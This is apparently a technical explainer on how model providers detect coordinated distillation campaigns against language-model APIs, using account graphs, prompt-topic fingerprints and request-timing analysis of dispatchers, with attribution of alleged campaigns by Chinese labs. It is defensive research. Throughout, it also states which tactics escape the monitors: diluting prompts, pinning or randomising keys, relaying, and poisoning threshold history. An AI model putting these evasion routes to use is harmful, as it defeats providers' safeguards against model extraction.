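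The agencies recommend monitoring subscription-to-usage ratios, new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and individual accounts with the throughput of a large business. SecureWorld lists other signs from the advisory, including similar registration and payment details, frequent switching between models, and pooled accounts. The advisory's summary gives no thresholds, so the measures in this table are suggestions.

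| Signal | A way to measure it | Common harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| High use for the subscription price | Monthly usage at API prices, divided by the fee | A programmer who runs coding agents overnight |
| Maximum use from the start | Share of the allowance used in the first 24 hours | A customer moving a product from another provider |
| Business-scale throughput | Tokens per hour compared with others on the same plan | A large one-off job |
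| Pooled accounts | Devices and addresses per account, and how evenly linked accounts divide the work | A small team with one login |
| Similar registration and payment details | Total weight of the links between accounts | A school that buys accounts in bulk |
| Rapid switching to new models | Share of a cluster's traffic that moves within a day of a release | An application that always calls the newest model |
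| Automatic failover | Traffic that reappears on other accounts soon after a block | A company gateway that retries failed requests by another route |

For the first signal, suppose a subscription costs $100 a month and an account's usage would cost $3,000 at API prices, a ratio of 30. This could be one very busy person, but a group sharing the subscription is more likely if the account also has 40 devices and is active around the clock. SecureWorld reports that the advisory singles out StepFun for organising access around pools of employee accounts and balancing sessions between them.

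A switch to a new model is more informative for a cluster of accounts than for a single account, since many customers try a new release on its first day. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Such a shift has to be compared with ordinary traffic, because a popular release can change everyone's usage at once. If 10 per cent of ordinary traffic moved that day, a cluster that moved 50 per cent would stand out.

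With automatic failover, software moves requests to another route when the provider blocks one. Anthropic saw something similar when it banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts and the traffic quickly moved to a second. An operator can use a ban to find replacement accounts by recording the cluster's volume and prompts beforehand, then searching for accounts whose traffic rises by a similar amount and resembles the banned cluster's.

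The search fails if the traffic moves to another company, so the agencies recommend correlating activity across model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators. A single provider may see only part of a campaign. In one of Anthropic's cases, Zhipu allegedly used another American laboratory's model to solve hacking exercises and Claude mainly to grade the answers. Anthropic could see the grading requests, while the other laboratory had the attempts at the exercises. SecureWorld points out that competing laboratories have no established way to share such records, and that the advisory doesn't specify who would organise the sharing or what legal protection the laboratories would have.

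None of these signals shows whether a customer has permission to distil a model. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's safety body, notes that developers sometimes authorise distillation, for example to adapt a model for the life sciences. An authorised customer with a large project could match several rows of the table. Checking a cluster against a list of authorised customers is especially important if the operator follows the advisory's suggestion to secretly alter the answers it gives suspected distillers.

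### From a cluster to an organisation

An account graph can show that accounts probably act together. Naming the organisation behind them is a separate inference, usually weaker because it depends on more assumptions. Suppose an analyst is 95 per cent sure that a group of accounts forms one proxy network. If it does, the analyst is 80 per cent sure that the suspicious requests all come from one customer of the network and, if that is also true, 80 per cent sure that the customer is a particular company. The chance that all three conclusions are correct is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 61 per cent.

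Proxy networks make it difficult to attribute an account's traffic to one company. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so attributing all of the pool's traffic to Alibaba would have blamed it for other companies' requests. Attributing individual requests is safer than attributing whole accounts. For instance, a fixed prompt could identify one client's requests within a mixed stream if no other client uses the same prompt.

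Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions and describes some of the evidence. Request metadata led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it combined metadata and infrastructure evidence with the timing of the company's public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. A match with an employee could mean the employee was using Claude privately through a reseller, but private use is a poor explanation for millions of similar requests. Anthropic has not published the metadata, so outsiders cannot check how well it matches.

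An operator can close accounts that used stolen cards without identifying the company behind them. Attribution matters more when the operator wants to act against everything one organisation controls, which Anthropic says it prefers to banning proxy accounts individually. It matters most when a government may impose penalties.

The inference from a company to its government is even weaker. The advisory describes the campaigns as "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction, and that knowing about a campaign is different from sponsoring it.

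### Denials and doubts

Liu Chang, a spokesman for China's embassy, rejected the accusations as a deliberate attack on the country's progress in AI, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. The denial doesn't address the account records, and outsiders can't settle the matter without access to them.

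The suspicion that the disclosures are partly lobbying has some basis. In its February announcement, Anthropic argues that distillation attacks strengthen the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy it already supported and that would hinder its competitors. SecureWorld calls the agencies' challenge to DeepSeek's published training costs an advocacy move and describes the advisory as part of a broader policy push. These interests are a good reason to want independent evidence, particularly for claims about how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models, but a much weaker reason to doubt that thousands of linked accounts existed.

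Another criticism concerns fairness. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American AI companies face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organisations over their own use of copyrighted work. The lawsuits are relevant to whether the companies deserve sympathy, but not to whether they grouped the accounts correctly.

The published accounts also contain unexplained discrepancies. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although they came out in August and September 2025. It also alleges that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic's report of the same month says Moonshot's relayed requests went mostly to Opus models and mentions no attempt on Fable except Zhipu's. The agencies may have had other evidence, or the two documents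 may cover different periods, but neither document gives enough detail to tell.

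## Finding coordinated accounts from what they ask

An attacker who gives every account its own card, device and home connection can leave few or no links in the account graph. The provider still receives every prompt, so it can look for accounts that ask suspiciously similar things.

Anthropic has found coordinated accounts this way. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that summarises conversations with Claude and groups the summaries by meaning. One large group came from many accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were acting together and removed them. In another case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt structure for sexual role-play. A simple text match would have missed several of these efforts. Anthropic doesn't automatically ban the accounts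 in such a group, because some may belong to innocent users. These cases don't show how many coordinated groups went unnoticed.

### Comparing accounts two at a time

The most direct test takes two accounts and checks whether their queries seem to come from the same source. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FDINet*, built one for image classifiers. For each image a client sends, the program takes the classifier's internal description of it at several layers and measures the distance to typical training images of the same class. With 100 typical images and five layers, each query becomes a list of 500 distances. The program then compares clients u and v with a t-test:

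t = (x̄ᵤ − x̄ᵥ) / (s × √(1/nᵤ + 1/nᵥ))

Here x̄ is a client's average distance, n is the number of lists from that client, and s measures how much the distances vary. The test gives a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. If the p-value is above 0.05, the program treats the two clients as colluding.

Yao and colleagues simulated a service with 100 clients, of whom 2 to 20 colluded, and reported an accuracy above 91 per cent for every attack. As written, their accuracy formula covers only pairs of the attacker's own clients, so it doesn't show how often the test would link two honest customers. The test's logic is also weak, because a high p-value means only that the program found no clear difference between two clients, and with few queries it may not find one between any two. Each simulated client sent 50,000 queries, far more than many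 campaign accounts send.

The test also confused two different attacks that took their images from the same collection, which suggests it detects a common source of queries, not a common operator. The test needs the model's training data and internal features, and Yao and colleagues left language models for future work. A large service would also have too many pairs to compare.

### One fingerprint per account

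*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, an October 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Snigdha Chandan Khilar, looks for whole groups of accounts instead. Khilar used WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and treated each anonymised network address as an account. The development data held about a million messages from 98,331 addresses, with the last 24 weeks as test weeks. Khilar then froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks of data that had not been used to develop it.

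Khilar inserted artificial campaigns of 50 colluding accounts into the test weeks. Each campaign sent about 1,640 queries a week, or about 33 per account. Ordinary accounts sent about as many, so query volume did not distinguish the colluding accounts from them.

The monitor first summarises each account's week as a topic fingerprint. It turns every query x into an embedding φ(x), picks a random direction ω, and computes

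ρ(ω) = e^(−iω·φ(x₁)) + … + e^(−iω·φ(xₙ))

where n is the account's number of queries and i is the square root of −1. Each term works like an arrow of length 1 whose angle depends on the query's topic. Ten queries on one topic give arrows that point roughly the same way and add up to a length near 10. Ten queries on unrelated topics give arrows that mostly cancel. Repeating the sum for 300 random directions produces the fingerprint.

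The next step removes whatever was normal in the preceding four weeks:

y = Σ^(−1/2) × (ρ − nμ) / √n

Here μ is the average contribution of one ordinary query, and Σ describes how these contributions vary. If many people asked about an election last month, an account that still asks about it won't stand out much.

The monitor then builds a cross-account matrix, a table with one row and one column per account. The entry for two accounts is the dot product of their y lists, divided by the length of the lists. It is large when both accounts depart from normal traffic in the same direction. The matrix's top eigenvector gives each account a weight, which is largest for the accounts that form the strongest pattern. The candidate group is the smallest set of accounts that carries half the total weight.

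Finally, the monitor scores the group by pooling its queries and measuring their concentration S at two scales:

T = log S(coarse) − log S(fine)

The coarse scale detects a shared subject and the fine scale detects near-duplicates, so a group scores high if it shares a subject without repeating wording. Both measurements come from the same group, so the effects of changes in the week's size and topics largely cancel out.

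### Hollowing

The matrix's diagonal entries, which compare each account with itself, are a weakness. An ordinary user with one strong interest has a very large diagonal entry and can dominate the top eigenvector without resembling any other user.

For example, suppose each account's y list has only two numbers, one for maths and one for chemistry. A student who asks only about chemistry has (0, 10), and three colluding accounts have (3, 0) each. The attacker who controls them might dilute the campaign with ordinary prompts, which would reduce each of their lists to (1.5, 0). The table gives each pattern's strength, which is its eigenvalue in the matrix (before dividing by the number of components).

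| | Chemistry student | Three colluders | Three diluted colluders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain matrix | 100 | 27 | 6.75 |
| Hollowed matrix | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The plain matrix points to the student. Hollowing deletes the diagonal and scales every account's list to the same length, so that only its direction counts:

R = Δ^(−1/2) × (YYᵀ − Δ) × Δ^(−1/2)

Y is the table of all the y lists with the average account subtracted (a step the example skips), and Δ contains only the diagonal of YYᵀ. The student now matches nobody, while each colluder matches the other two perfectly, even when its traffic is diluted. In real traffic, ordinary prompts also blur a colluder's direction, so dilution still makes detection harder.

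### The most distinctive ordinary users

A monitor like this will always find some group, because a homework deadline or a company's scripts can make harmless accounts look alike. Khilar's central result is that the monitor can detect a campaign only when the campaign looks more unusual than any group of ordinary users that week. If the operator accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks, the campaign must score above the level that harmless groups exceed in only that share of weeks. Khilar acknowledges that this nearly restates the definition of a threshold, but the result is useful because an operator can measure that level without ever having seen a campaign.

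Sometimes a harmless group of accounts behaves exactly as the campaign does. If such a group appears in a share π of weeks, and false alarms are allowed in at most a share α of weeks, no test of the queries can catch the campaign in more than α/π of the weeks it runs. With α at 1 per cent and π at 10 per cent, the best possible detection rate is 10 per cent.

To measure benign coordination, Khilar divided the top eigenvalue of the hollowed matrix by its value after shuffling queries among accounts. A ratio of 1 would mean that real users were no more coordinated than expected by chance. The ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the later weeks, so an operator would need to keep measuring it.

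Shuffled traffic is a poor basis for setting a threshold because shuffling breaks up the harmless groups that the monitor has to tolerate. Khilar instead used whole past weeks and set the threshold at the score that only 1 per cent of past harmless windows exceeded. Thresholds also need updating as traffic changes. When Khilar set them once, using early weeks, the monitor gave false alarms in 12 per cent of later weeks.

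MMD, the comparison of prompt mixes described earlier, performed particularly poorly on real weeks. On Khilar's development weeks, its false alarm rate was 11.6 per cent against an intended 1 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent in the test by Liu and colleagues. It caught 60 per cent of campaigns made of maths problems, while the plain-matrix monitor caught 93 per cent with 0.7 per cent false alarms. When Khilar chose thresholds afterwards to hold both at 1 per cent false alarms, the plain matrix caught 80 per cent and MMD 58 per cent, so a badly placed threshold does not fully explain MMD's poor results.

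### Results on the untouched weeks

The table gives the percentage of cases in which each monitor raised an alarm in the 17 untouched weeks, using windows of 64 to 252 accounts. The last column gives the results for a version that scores up to 20 groups from the hollowed matrix and keeps the highest score.

| Traffic added to the week | Plain matrix | Hollowed matrix | Hollowed, up to 20 groups |
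|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Maths problems from a training dataset | 86 | 100 | 97 |
| Half maths problems, half real users' prompts | 0 | 57 | 0 |
| Prompts chosen to match ordinary traffic closely | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Random real prompts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless maths benchmark, 10 accounts | 87 | 100 | 97 |
| Harmless maths benchmark, 3 accounts | 88 | 34 | 93 |

Hollowing improved detection of diluted campaigns. It caught 50 to 57 per cent of them across three random versions, 89 per cent with a different embedding model, and 96 per cent when the window included every account that sent at least five queries that week. Scoring more groups reduced detection of these campaigns because the threshold then had to allow for the most unusual of 20 harmless groups.

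All the monitors depend on the campaign having a narrow subject. In the development weeks, the plain-matrix monitor caught 62 per cent of campaigns that used a programming dataset but only 1 per cent of those that used a broad mix of instructions.

When that monitor did raise an alarm over the maths campaign, 94 to 100 per cent of the accounts it flagged were colluders, but it caught only 12 to 31 per cent of the campaign, or about 6 to 15 of the 50 accounts. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar's later paper, starts from a short, reliable list like this and uses timing to look for the remaining accounts.

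### Waiting for enough evidence

A campaign that is only slightly more distinctive than ordinary users may still become detectable over several weeks. The average wait for the best possible test is about

ln(1/α) / D weeks

where α is the acceptable probability of a false alarm and D measures how much a typical week's score favours "campaign" over "no campaign". With α = 1 per cent and D = 0.5 per week, the wait is 4.6 / 0.5, or about nine weeks. Put another way, each week multiplies the odds of a campaign by e^0.5, or about 1.65 on average, and after nine weeks the odds have grown roughly a hundredfold. If better disguise halves D, the wait doubles to about 18 weeks. If D is zero, the evidence never accumulates.

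The formula assumes that the campaign continues throughout, that weekly scores are independent, and that the operator knows how scores behave with and without a campaign. An operator won't know the last of these, so Khilar ranked each week's score against scores from past harmless weeks. This method limits how much evidence one week can add, so even an obvious campaign takes about three weeks to confirm.

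An ordinary weekly threshold reacts sooner but raises more false alarms over time. With a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent a week, the chance of at least one in 16 weeks is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28 per cent, close to the quarter that Khilar observed. Khilar did not measure how long the slower method takes with the hollowed matrix, the combination an operator would most want to use.

The attacker keeps collecting answers during the wait. At 1,640 queries a week, a nine-week delay gives the attacker nearly 15,000.

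### What staying hidden costs the attacker

An attacker gains little from evading the monitor if the answers don't improve their copy of the model. To measure any improvement, Khilar trained a small model, SmolLM2-360M, on the prompts and answers that each campaign would have collected, then tested it on 400 school maths problems. It solved 3.5 per cent of them before training.

Its score rose by 10.4 percentage points with 3,000 queries from the maths dataset. A campaign of the same size diluted by half gained 7.6 points, roughly what 1,000 undiluted queries achieved. Two kinds of campaign that evaded every monitor gained 2.2 and 4.4 points. The better of the two kept about 42 per cent of the gain from the undiluted 3,000-query campaign, which was easily detected. The attacker struggled to find enough prompts that were both useful for training and typical of ordinary users.

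Disguising the prompts no longer hurts the copy's training when the copy already has most of the skill. A different small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gained 9.8 points from 100 maths prompts and no more from 900, apparently because it only needed to learn the answer format. Disguising the prompts did not measurably reduce that gain. The laboratories in Anthropic's reports already have capable models, and it is unclear which of these two cases they resemble more.

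Detecting a campaign quickly doesn't undo what the attacker has already learned. Even the undiluted campaign, which was usually caught in its first week, had gained 8.8 points from its 1,640 answers by then.

The 42 per cent figure comes from one small student model, one subject and two training runs per campaign. A gain of 4.4 points is about 18 more problems solved out of 400. The answers came from existing datasets and chat logs, so a campaign that collected fresh answers from a stronger model might gain more.

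### Small campaigns in large populations

In the main tests, the 50 colluders made up 14 to 50 per cent of the accounts in a window, but they would be 0.05 per cent of a service with 100,000 accounts. Even the 24,000 accounts that Anthropic reported in February, which served three laboratories, would be 2.4 per cent of a service with a million accounts. At shares of 2.5 per cent or less, Khilar found no monitor that combined a low false-alarm rate with useful detection.

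The program struggled to find the right accounts. In a population of 10,000, the 50 colluders still scored above the threshold when Khilar told the program who they were. Without that information, it chose harmless groups with stronger patterns. Scoring up to 20 groups recovered nearly all undiluted campaigns, but only with thresholds that Khilar set using the test weeks. With thresholds an operator could set, false alarms were at least 5 per cent. Dividing the population into small batches didn't help either, because a batch might contain only one colluder, leaving no group to find.

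Research on detecting cyberattacks found a similar limit. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that groups requests across accounts. It caught simulated attacks about 30 per cent earlier than a monitor that read each conversation separately, but this advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew.

Prompts are more useful at this scale if payment or network records have already exposed part of the campaign. Khilar gave the program 15 of the 50 colluders (30 per cent) and added the 50 accounts that matched them most closely in the hollowed matrix. This recovered 96 to 100 per cent of the campaign in populations of 2,500 to 10,000. Khilar assumed that the analyst knew the campaign's size, so results in practice would probably be worse. Even so, an operator with an account graph has more reason to use the hollowed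 matrix to extend known clusters than to search the whole service.

Detection could be easier or harder on real API traffic than in these tests. WildChat is consumer chat, with few of the automated pipelines that an API serves, and the tests used network addresses as a rough substitute for accounts. The untouched period had only 17 weeks, and two or three of them produced all the false alarms in the main test, so the 2 per cent rate is imprecise. Before running the experiments, Khilar recorded 184 predictions, and 74 of them failed. Publishing them makes the study more credible, but so many failures are a good reason to expect unexpected results on another service.

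### Harmless benchmarks

The monitors can't distinguish a distiller from a customer who is testing the model. In the development weeks, harmless accounts working through a maths benchmark set off the plain-matrix monitor in 79 to 80 per cent of weeks, about as often as extraction did. The hollowed-matrix monitor flagged benchmarks run from three accounts less often, but in the main test on the untouched weeks it flagged every benchmark run from ten accounts.

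The monitor caught coordinated questions written by people more often than generated ones, at 94 per cent against 79, although Khilar had expected the score to recognise artificially generated training data. The monitor responds to any group of accounts that concentrates on a subject ordinary users rarely raise. Benchmarks with questions from many subjects set it off in only 2 to 7 per cent of weeks.

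An operator could ask customers to register large evaluations in advance. An attacker could register one too, so a reviewer would still need to check who the customer is and what the contract allows.

### A contaminated history

Setting the threshold from past weeks is risky if the campaign was already running then. When the campaign grew gradually through the eight weeks before the test, detection fell from 98 to 32 per cent with the hollowed matrix, and from 89 per cent to zero with the version that scores up to 20 groups.

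A long history offers little protection against contamination, because the threshold depends on the highest 1 per cent of past scores and a single contaminated week in a 50-week history supplies 2 per cent of all the scores. Liu and colleagues' MMD detector had a related weakness when attack prompts entered its reference pool.

Khilar recommends keeping a frozen copy of older traffic alongside the recent history and watching for unexplained changes in the threshold. In a development test of the plain-matrix monitor, contamination cut detection from 95 to 12 per cent, and a frozen copy brought it back only to 44 per cent, with 5.2 per cent false alarms. The copy also becomes outdated as ordinary users change what they ask. Randomised throttling, which tests how accounts react when the provider slows some of them down, doesn't rely on past traffic in this way.

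### Relays

A monitor that has only the queries may be unable to detect relays. The disguised campaigns in Khilar's tests ran short of prompts that were both useful and ordinary, but a relay's customers keep supplying them. If the relay's accounts send the same mix of prompts as real users, π is 1, because real users behave this way every week. The α/π limit is then at its strictest, and the monitor catches the relay no more often than it raises a false alarm.

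Relayed traffic may not match that closely. An account that carries several people's conversations could jump between unrelated subjects and writing styles within minutes, and a relay that forwards only its most valuable requests would have an unusual mix of topics. A monitor might be able to detect either pattern. Khilar did not simulate a relay and calls doing so the most important remaining experiment. Moonshot's alleged relay, at about six requests per account per day, would also provide very little text for each fingerprint.

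## Finding coordinated accounts from when they ask

The timing of requests can link accounts even when their prompts look ordinary. A provider needs to record only when each request arrived and when its answer ended, and doesn't have to keep any text. Much of the earlier work on timing studied social networks and looked for lockstep, meaning groups of accounts that do the same things at about the same time.

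### Accounts that act together

Facebook used a lockstep detector against people who sold fake Likes for Pages, the profiles of businesses and other organisations on the site. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) defines a suspicious group as at least n users and m Pages, with all n users liking each Page within the same period. The paper's example uses 20 users, 5 Pages and one week because Facebook keeps its real limits secret.

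Suppose an attacker has 1,000 accounts and wants to promote 100 Pages. Without a detector, they could add 100,000 Likes at once. Under the example limits, an attacker who worked through the Pages one by one could add 1,000 Likes to each of four Pages but only 19 to each of the other 96 before forming a suspicious group. That is 5,824 Likes in total. A rule about groups can therefore be much stricter than any limit Facebook could reasonably set for one person.

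Facebook's investigators checked 22 randomly chosen groups that the detector had caught, and all 22 were fraudulent. Thirteen came from malicious browser extensions and five from fake accounts, so many of the accounts probably belonged to real people who didn't know what their browsers were doing.

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, extended the idea to actions that people repeat, such as uploading photos. Their system, SynchroTrap, matches two actions if they involve the same object (an IP address, for example) and happen within a set time, such as an hour. It then compares accounts over a longer period, such as a week:

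similarity = matched actions / all distinct actions by either account

If one account uploads ten photos, another uploads eight, and six of the uploads match, the similarity is 6 / (10 + 8 − 6) = 0.5. SynchroTrap puts similar accounts into groups and reports the large ones. In one month at Facebook and Instagram, it found more than two million malicious accounts. Security specialists inspected a sample of these and judged that over 99 per cent of the sample had been correctly identified. Cao and colleagues suggest that attackers' accounts act at around the same time because the attackers have few machines and their customers set deadlines.

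The results depend heavily on how close in time two actions must be for their accounts to be linked. In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) used data on 14 known influence campaigns and linked accounts that reposted the same post within windows of ten seconds to one day. The shortest windows often produced groups made up almost entirely of campaign accounts, but in some campaigns such groups were rare. Longer windows revealed slower campaigns but also linked ordinary users who had reposted the same posts. Protesters coordinate their posts too, so a group found with even a well-chosen window may not be malicious.

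A model provider could look for lockstep among accounts that use the same prompt template. But unlike a seller of Likes, who needs many accounts to act on the same Page, someone copying a model needs each question answered only once, and so has good reason to divide the questions among their accounts.

### Accounts that take turns

*Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, November 2026) studies how model extraction programs divide their work. A typical program has several workers, each running in a closed loop, which means it sends a request, waits for the whole answer and then sends the next. The dispatcher is the client code that chooses which API key each request uses.

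Suppose eight workers share 40 keys. At most eight requests are in progress at any moment, and a worker that finishes a request on one key soon starts one on another. Activity moves from key to key while the total number of requests in progress stays steady. Forty unrelated customers send requests independently, so their total rises and falls by chance.

The occupancy ratio measures this difference:

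R = Var(ΣXᵢ) / ΣVar(Xᵢ)

Xᵢ is the number of requests key i has in progress at a given moment. Var is the variance, which measures how much a number changes over time. The table shows two keys at four moments, with 1 for busy and 0 for idle.

| Pattern | Key A | Key B | Total | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Unrelated | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
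| Busy together | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2 |

Each key is busy half the time, so each has a variance of 0.25, and the two variances add up to 0.5. The variance of the total is 0, 0.5 or 1, which gives the three values of R. An R below 1 means the keys take turns, an R near 1 means they look independent, and an R above 1 means they tend to be busy together.

If K workers are each busy for a share p of the time and choose at random from M keys, the expected ratio is (1 − p) / (1 − p/M). For eight workers busy 80 per cent of the time and sharing 40 keys, this is 0.2 / 0.98, or about 0.2. Khilar tested the ratio on a small language model with simulated customers and campaigns. Random groups of 40 ordinary users averaged 1.00, while 40 keys used by eight workers choosing at random scored about 0.08. An overloaded server can push the ratio above 1, because all answers slow down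 together, but it does not make unrelated users appear to take turns.

Some dispatchers leave other marks in the logs, and a few leave none.

| Dispatcher | How it chooses a key | Mark in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | At random for each request | R well below 1 |
| Shared counter | All workers take the next key from one list | Activity moves through the keys in a fixed order |
| Separate counters | Each worker goes through the list alone | The same key usually follows a given key |
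| Rotation on refusal | Uses a key until it reaches its request limit | Another key starts within 0.3 seconds of a refusal |
| Relay with a counter | Forwards users' requests on the next key in a list | Activity moves in a fixed order, but R is close to 1 or above it |
| Relay with random keys | Forwards users' requests on any key | None |
| Pinned keys | Each worker always uses its own key | None |

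With a shared counter, neighbouring keys on the client's list are in use at overlapping times, so an analyst can work out the order of the list from the logs. This could help predict which key the campaign will use after a ban.

### Counting the workers

The same timestamps give an estimate of how many workers are behind a group of keys. Little's law, a result from the study of queues, says that

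workers = requests per second × seconds per cycle

A cycle is the time from when a worker starts one request to when it starts the next. If each worker waits three seconds for an answer and then pauses for one second, its cycle is four seconds. If the keys together send two requests a second, there are 2 × 4 = 8 workers. The analyst can read the request rate and answer times from the logs, and can estimate the pause by looking for the extra requests that start shortly after each answer ends.

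In Khilar's live tests, the estimated number of workers was usually within half a worker of the true number when the workers were always busy. For a program that sent each request on two keys and kept whichever answer came first, the estimate was about nine when the true number was six.

The calculation also shows that a large campaign may need few workers. At its peak, Alibaba's alleged campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges in a day, or about 35 a second. If each cycle took ten seconds, around 350 workers could have handled that traffic, and only about a tenth of the campaign's more than 3,500 accounts would have been in use at once.

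### Finding the rest of a campaign

Timing is most useful once the provider already has a few campaign accounts, known as a seed. The seed might come from a content monitor or a shared payment card. Khilar's method scores every other active key in three ways:

- whether it is busy when the seed keys are idle
- whether its requests tend to start within a second of a seed key's answer ending, or the reverse
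- whether it is busy at the same times as the seed keys

The program chooses among the scores by hiding each seed key in turn and checking which score ranks the hidden keys highest. It then uses that score for all the other keys, so the analyst doesn't need to know which dispatcher the campaign uses.

Khilar measured the rankings by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen campaign key ranks above a randomly chosen unrelated key. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. In a live test with 742 keys, the seed was 20 per cent of each pool (a group of keys under one dispatcher). After 20 minutes, the AUC was 0.92 to 1.00 for four types of pool, including a shuffling campaign and a company spreading its own work over ten keys. The AUC was lower for a shared counter (0.72) and for keys that a worker kept for a minute at a time (0.64 to 0.74). In an earlier test, the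 method was no better than chance for AI agents that used one key for a whole task.

The method also worked against a background of real traffic. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) presents a year of request logs from Chutes, a public platform for running language models. Khilar took three separate hours from these logs, with 1,611 to 3,069 active accounts in each, and added simulated campaigns that used the real answer times. Khilar used one hour for development and the other two to test the finished program. For the same four types of pool, the AUC was 0.94 to 1.00 in every hour.

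Even with a high AUC, an analyst may have to check many unrelated accounts. With an AUC of 0.95 and 3,000 unrelated accounts, each campaign account ranks below 150 unrelated ones on average, although a few badly ranked campaign accounts may account for much of that average. In a live test with 703 keys, Khilar selected as many top-ranked keys as the campaign's pool contained. For the shuffling campaign, 72 per cent of the selected keys belonged to the pool, compared with only 29 per cent when a dispatcher always chose the least busy key. A real analyst would also have to guess the size of the pool.

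The provider should collect the timing data before it bans the seed accounts, because a ban stops the traffic the method needs. In the 742-key test, ten minutes of data gave an AUC of 0.82 to 0.98 for the four easier types. Khilar cites a provider whose classifiers often ban distillation accounts within two hours, which would usually leave enough time to collect the data.

### Searching without a seed

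If a campaign never sets off another alarm, the provider has no seed to start from, so the program has to compare all the accounts. This worked in the live tests but failed on production traffic. Khilar added a simulated shared-counter campaign to each of the three hours of traffic, and the search missed it every time.

Among thousands of unrelated accounts, some will seem to take turns by chance. The time needed to see a real pattern through this noise is roughly

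T = κ² × N × τ / θ²

where N is the number of accounts, θ is the strength of the pattern, τ is how long an account's activity stays similar to itself, and κ is a correction that the provider measures on its own traffic. Twice as many accounts need twice as long, and a pattern twice as strong needs a quarter of the time. With κ from simulations and τ from a live test, finding a strong pattern among 100,000 keys would take about 3.4 hours. The larger κ on production traffic made the required time about 2.8 times longer.

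The search found one group of 46 real accounts that behaved like a relay. Each completed between 183 and 191 requests in the hour, almost all to the same model. If requests had been assigned to accounts at random, the counts would typically have differed from the average by about 14. A shared counter explains the nearly equal counts much better. In a later search limited to busier accounts, Khilar found a similar group of 56 in another hour.

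Nobody outside the platform can tell whether these groups were doing anything wrong, and sharing accounts may be legitimate there. Companies that divide one queue of work among several keys produce the same timing patterns as a campaign, and the program gave Khilar's simulated company the same label as a shuffling campaign. If ten honest groups share a dispatcher for every campaign that does, only one in 11 correctly linked groups will be a campaign. The provider can exclude keys that belong to one billing account, but that still leaves resellers and teams with separate accounts. The provider therefore needs other evidence before acting on an alarm based on timing alone. Starting from a seed helps only if the seed itself shows signs of extraction, since the method would link an honest company's keys just as readily.

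Attackers can escape even a perfect timing test by giving each worker its own key or by relaying requests through keys chosen at random. A worker that always uses its own key looks the same as a customer running an ordinary batch job, and a steady relay that picks keys at random can look like a set of independent customers. As with prompts, no test can catch such campaigns more often than it flags honest customers who behave in the same way. Hiding like this can still slow the attacker. In simulations with tight request limits and few workers, the fastest campaigns that escaped every timing test kept 55 to 61 per cent of their normal speed, while with looser limits they kept almost all of it.

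### Small random delays

A provider can get stronger evidence by changing its own service slightly and watching which accounts react. In Khilar's test, the provider secretly finishes about half of its answers, chosen at random, 150 milliseconds late. If a worker moves from key A to key B after a delayed answer, its next request on B also starts late. The provider compares how long other suspected keys take, on average, to start a request after delayed and undelayed answers. Unrelated requests reduce the difference. If half of the requests that follow come from the same worker, the expected difference is about 75 milliseconds.

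The random coin toss makes this comparison fair. Two unrelated customers may often be active together because both work office hours, but office hours affect heads and tails equally. To calculate how easily chance would produce the result, the provider can reassign the heads and tails at random, say 1,999 times, and recalculate the difference each time. If none of the reassignments gives a difference as large as the real one, the p-value is 1/2,000, or 0.0005. The calculation is valid whatever ordinary traffic looks like, because the provider made the coin tosses itself.

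In two live tests, this method linked the two halves of the shuffling and counter-based campaigns with a p-value of 0.0005. None of the 50 groups of simulated ordinary users in each test had a p-value below 0.01. The method linked the honest company's keys just as clearly, so the delays can show that keys are connected but not for what purpose. It missed the connection when the client's software paused irregularly or when a dispatcher nearly always returned to the same key.

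The delay made the average answer finish 76 milliseconds later. A reader would hardly notice, because the text is already on the screen, but a program that needs the complete answer has to wait the full delay. On an overloaded server, the median answer time rose from 5.69 to 5.76 seconds. Clients could easily recognise a pause at the end of an answer. Spreading the delay over the whole answer made the delay much harder to recognise but slowed the text slightly for human readers. Khilar recommends delaying only keys already under suspicion, so most customers are unaffected.

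### Random throttling

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* proposes a slower test, in which the provider limits how many requests a suspected group of accounts can make. If the accounts belong to a campaign, the dispatcher may move the blocked work to accounts that the provider hasn't identified yet.

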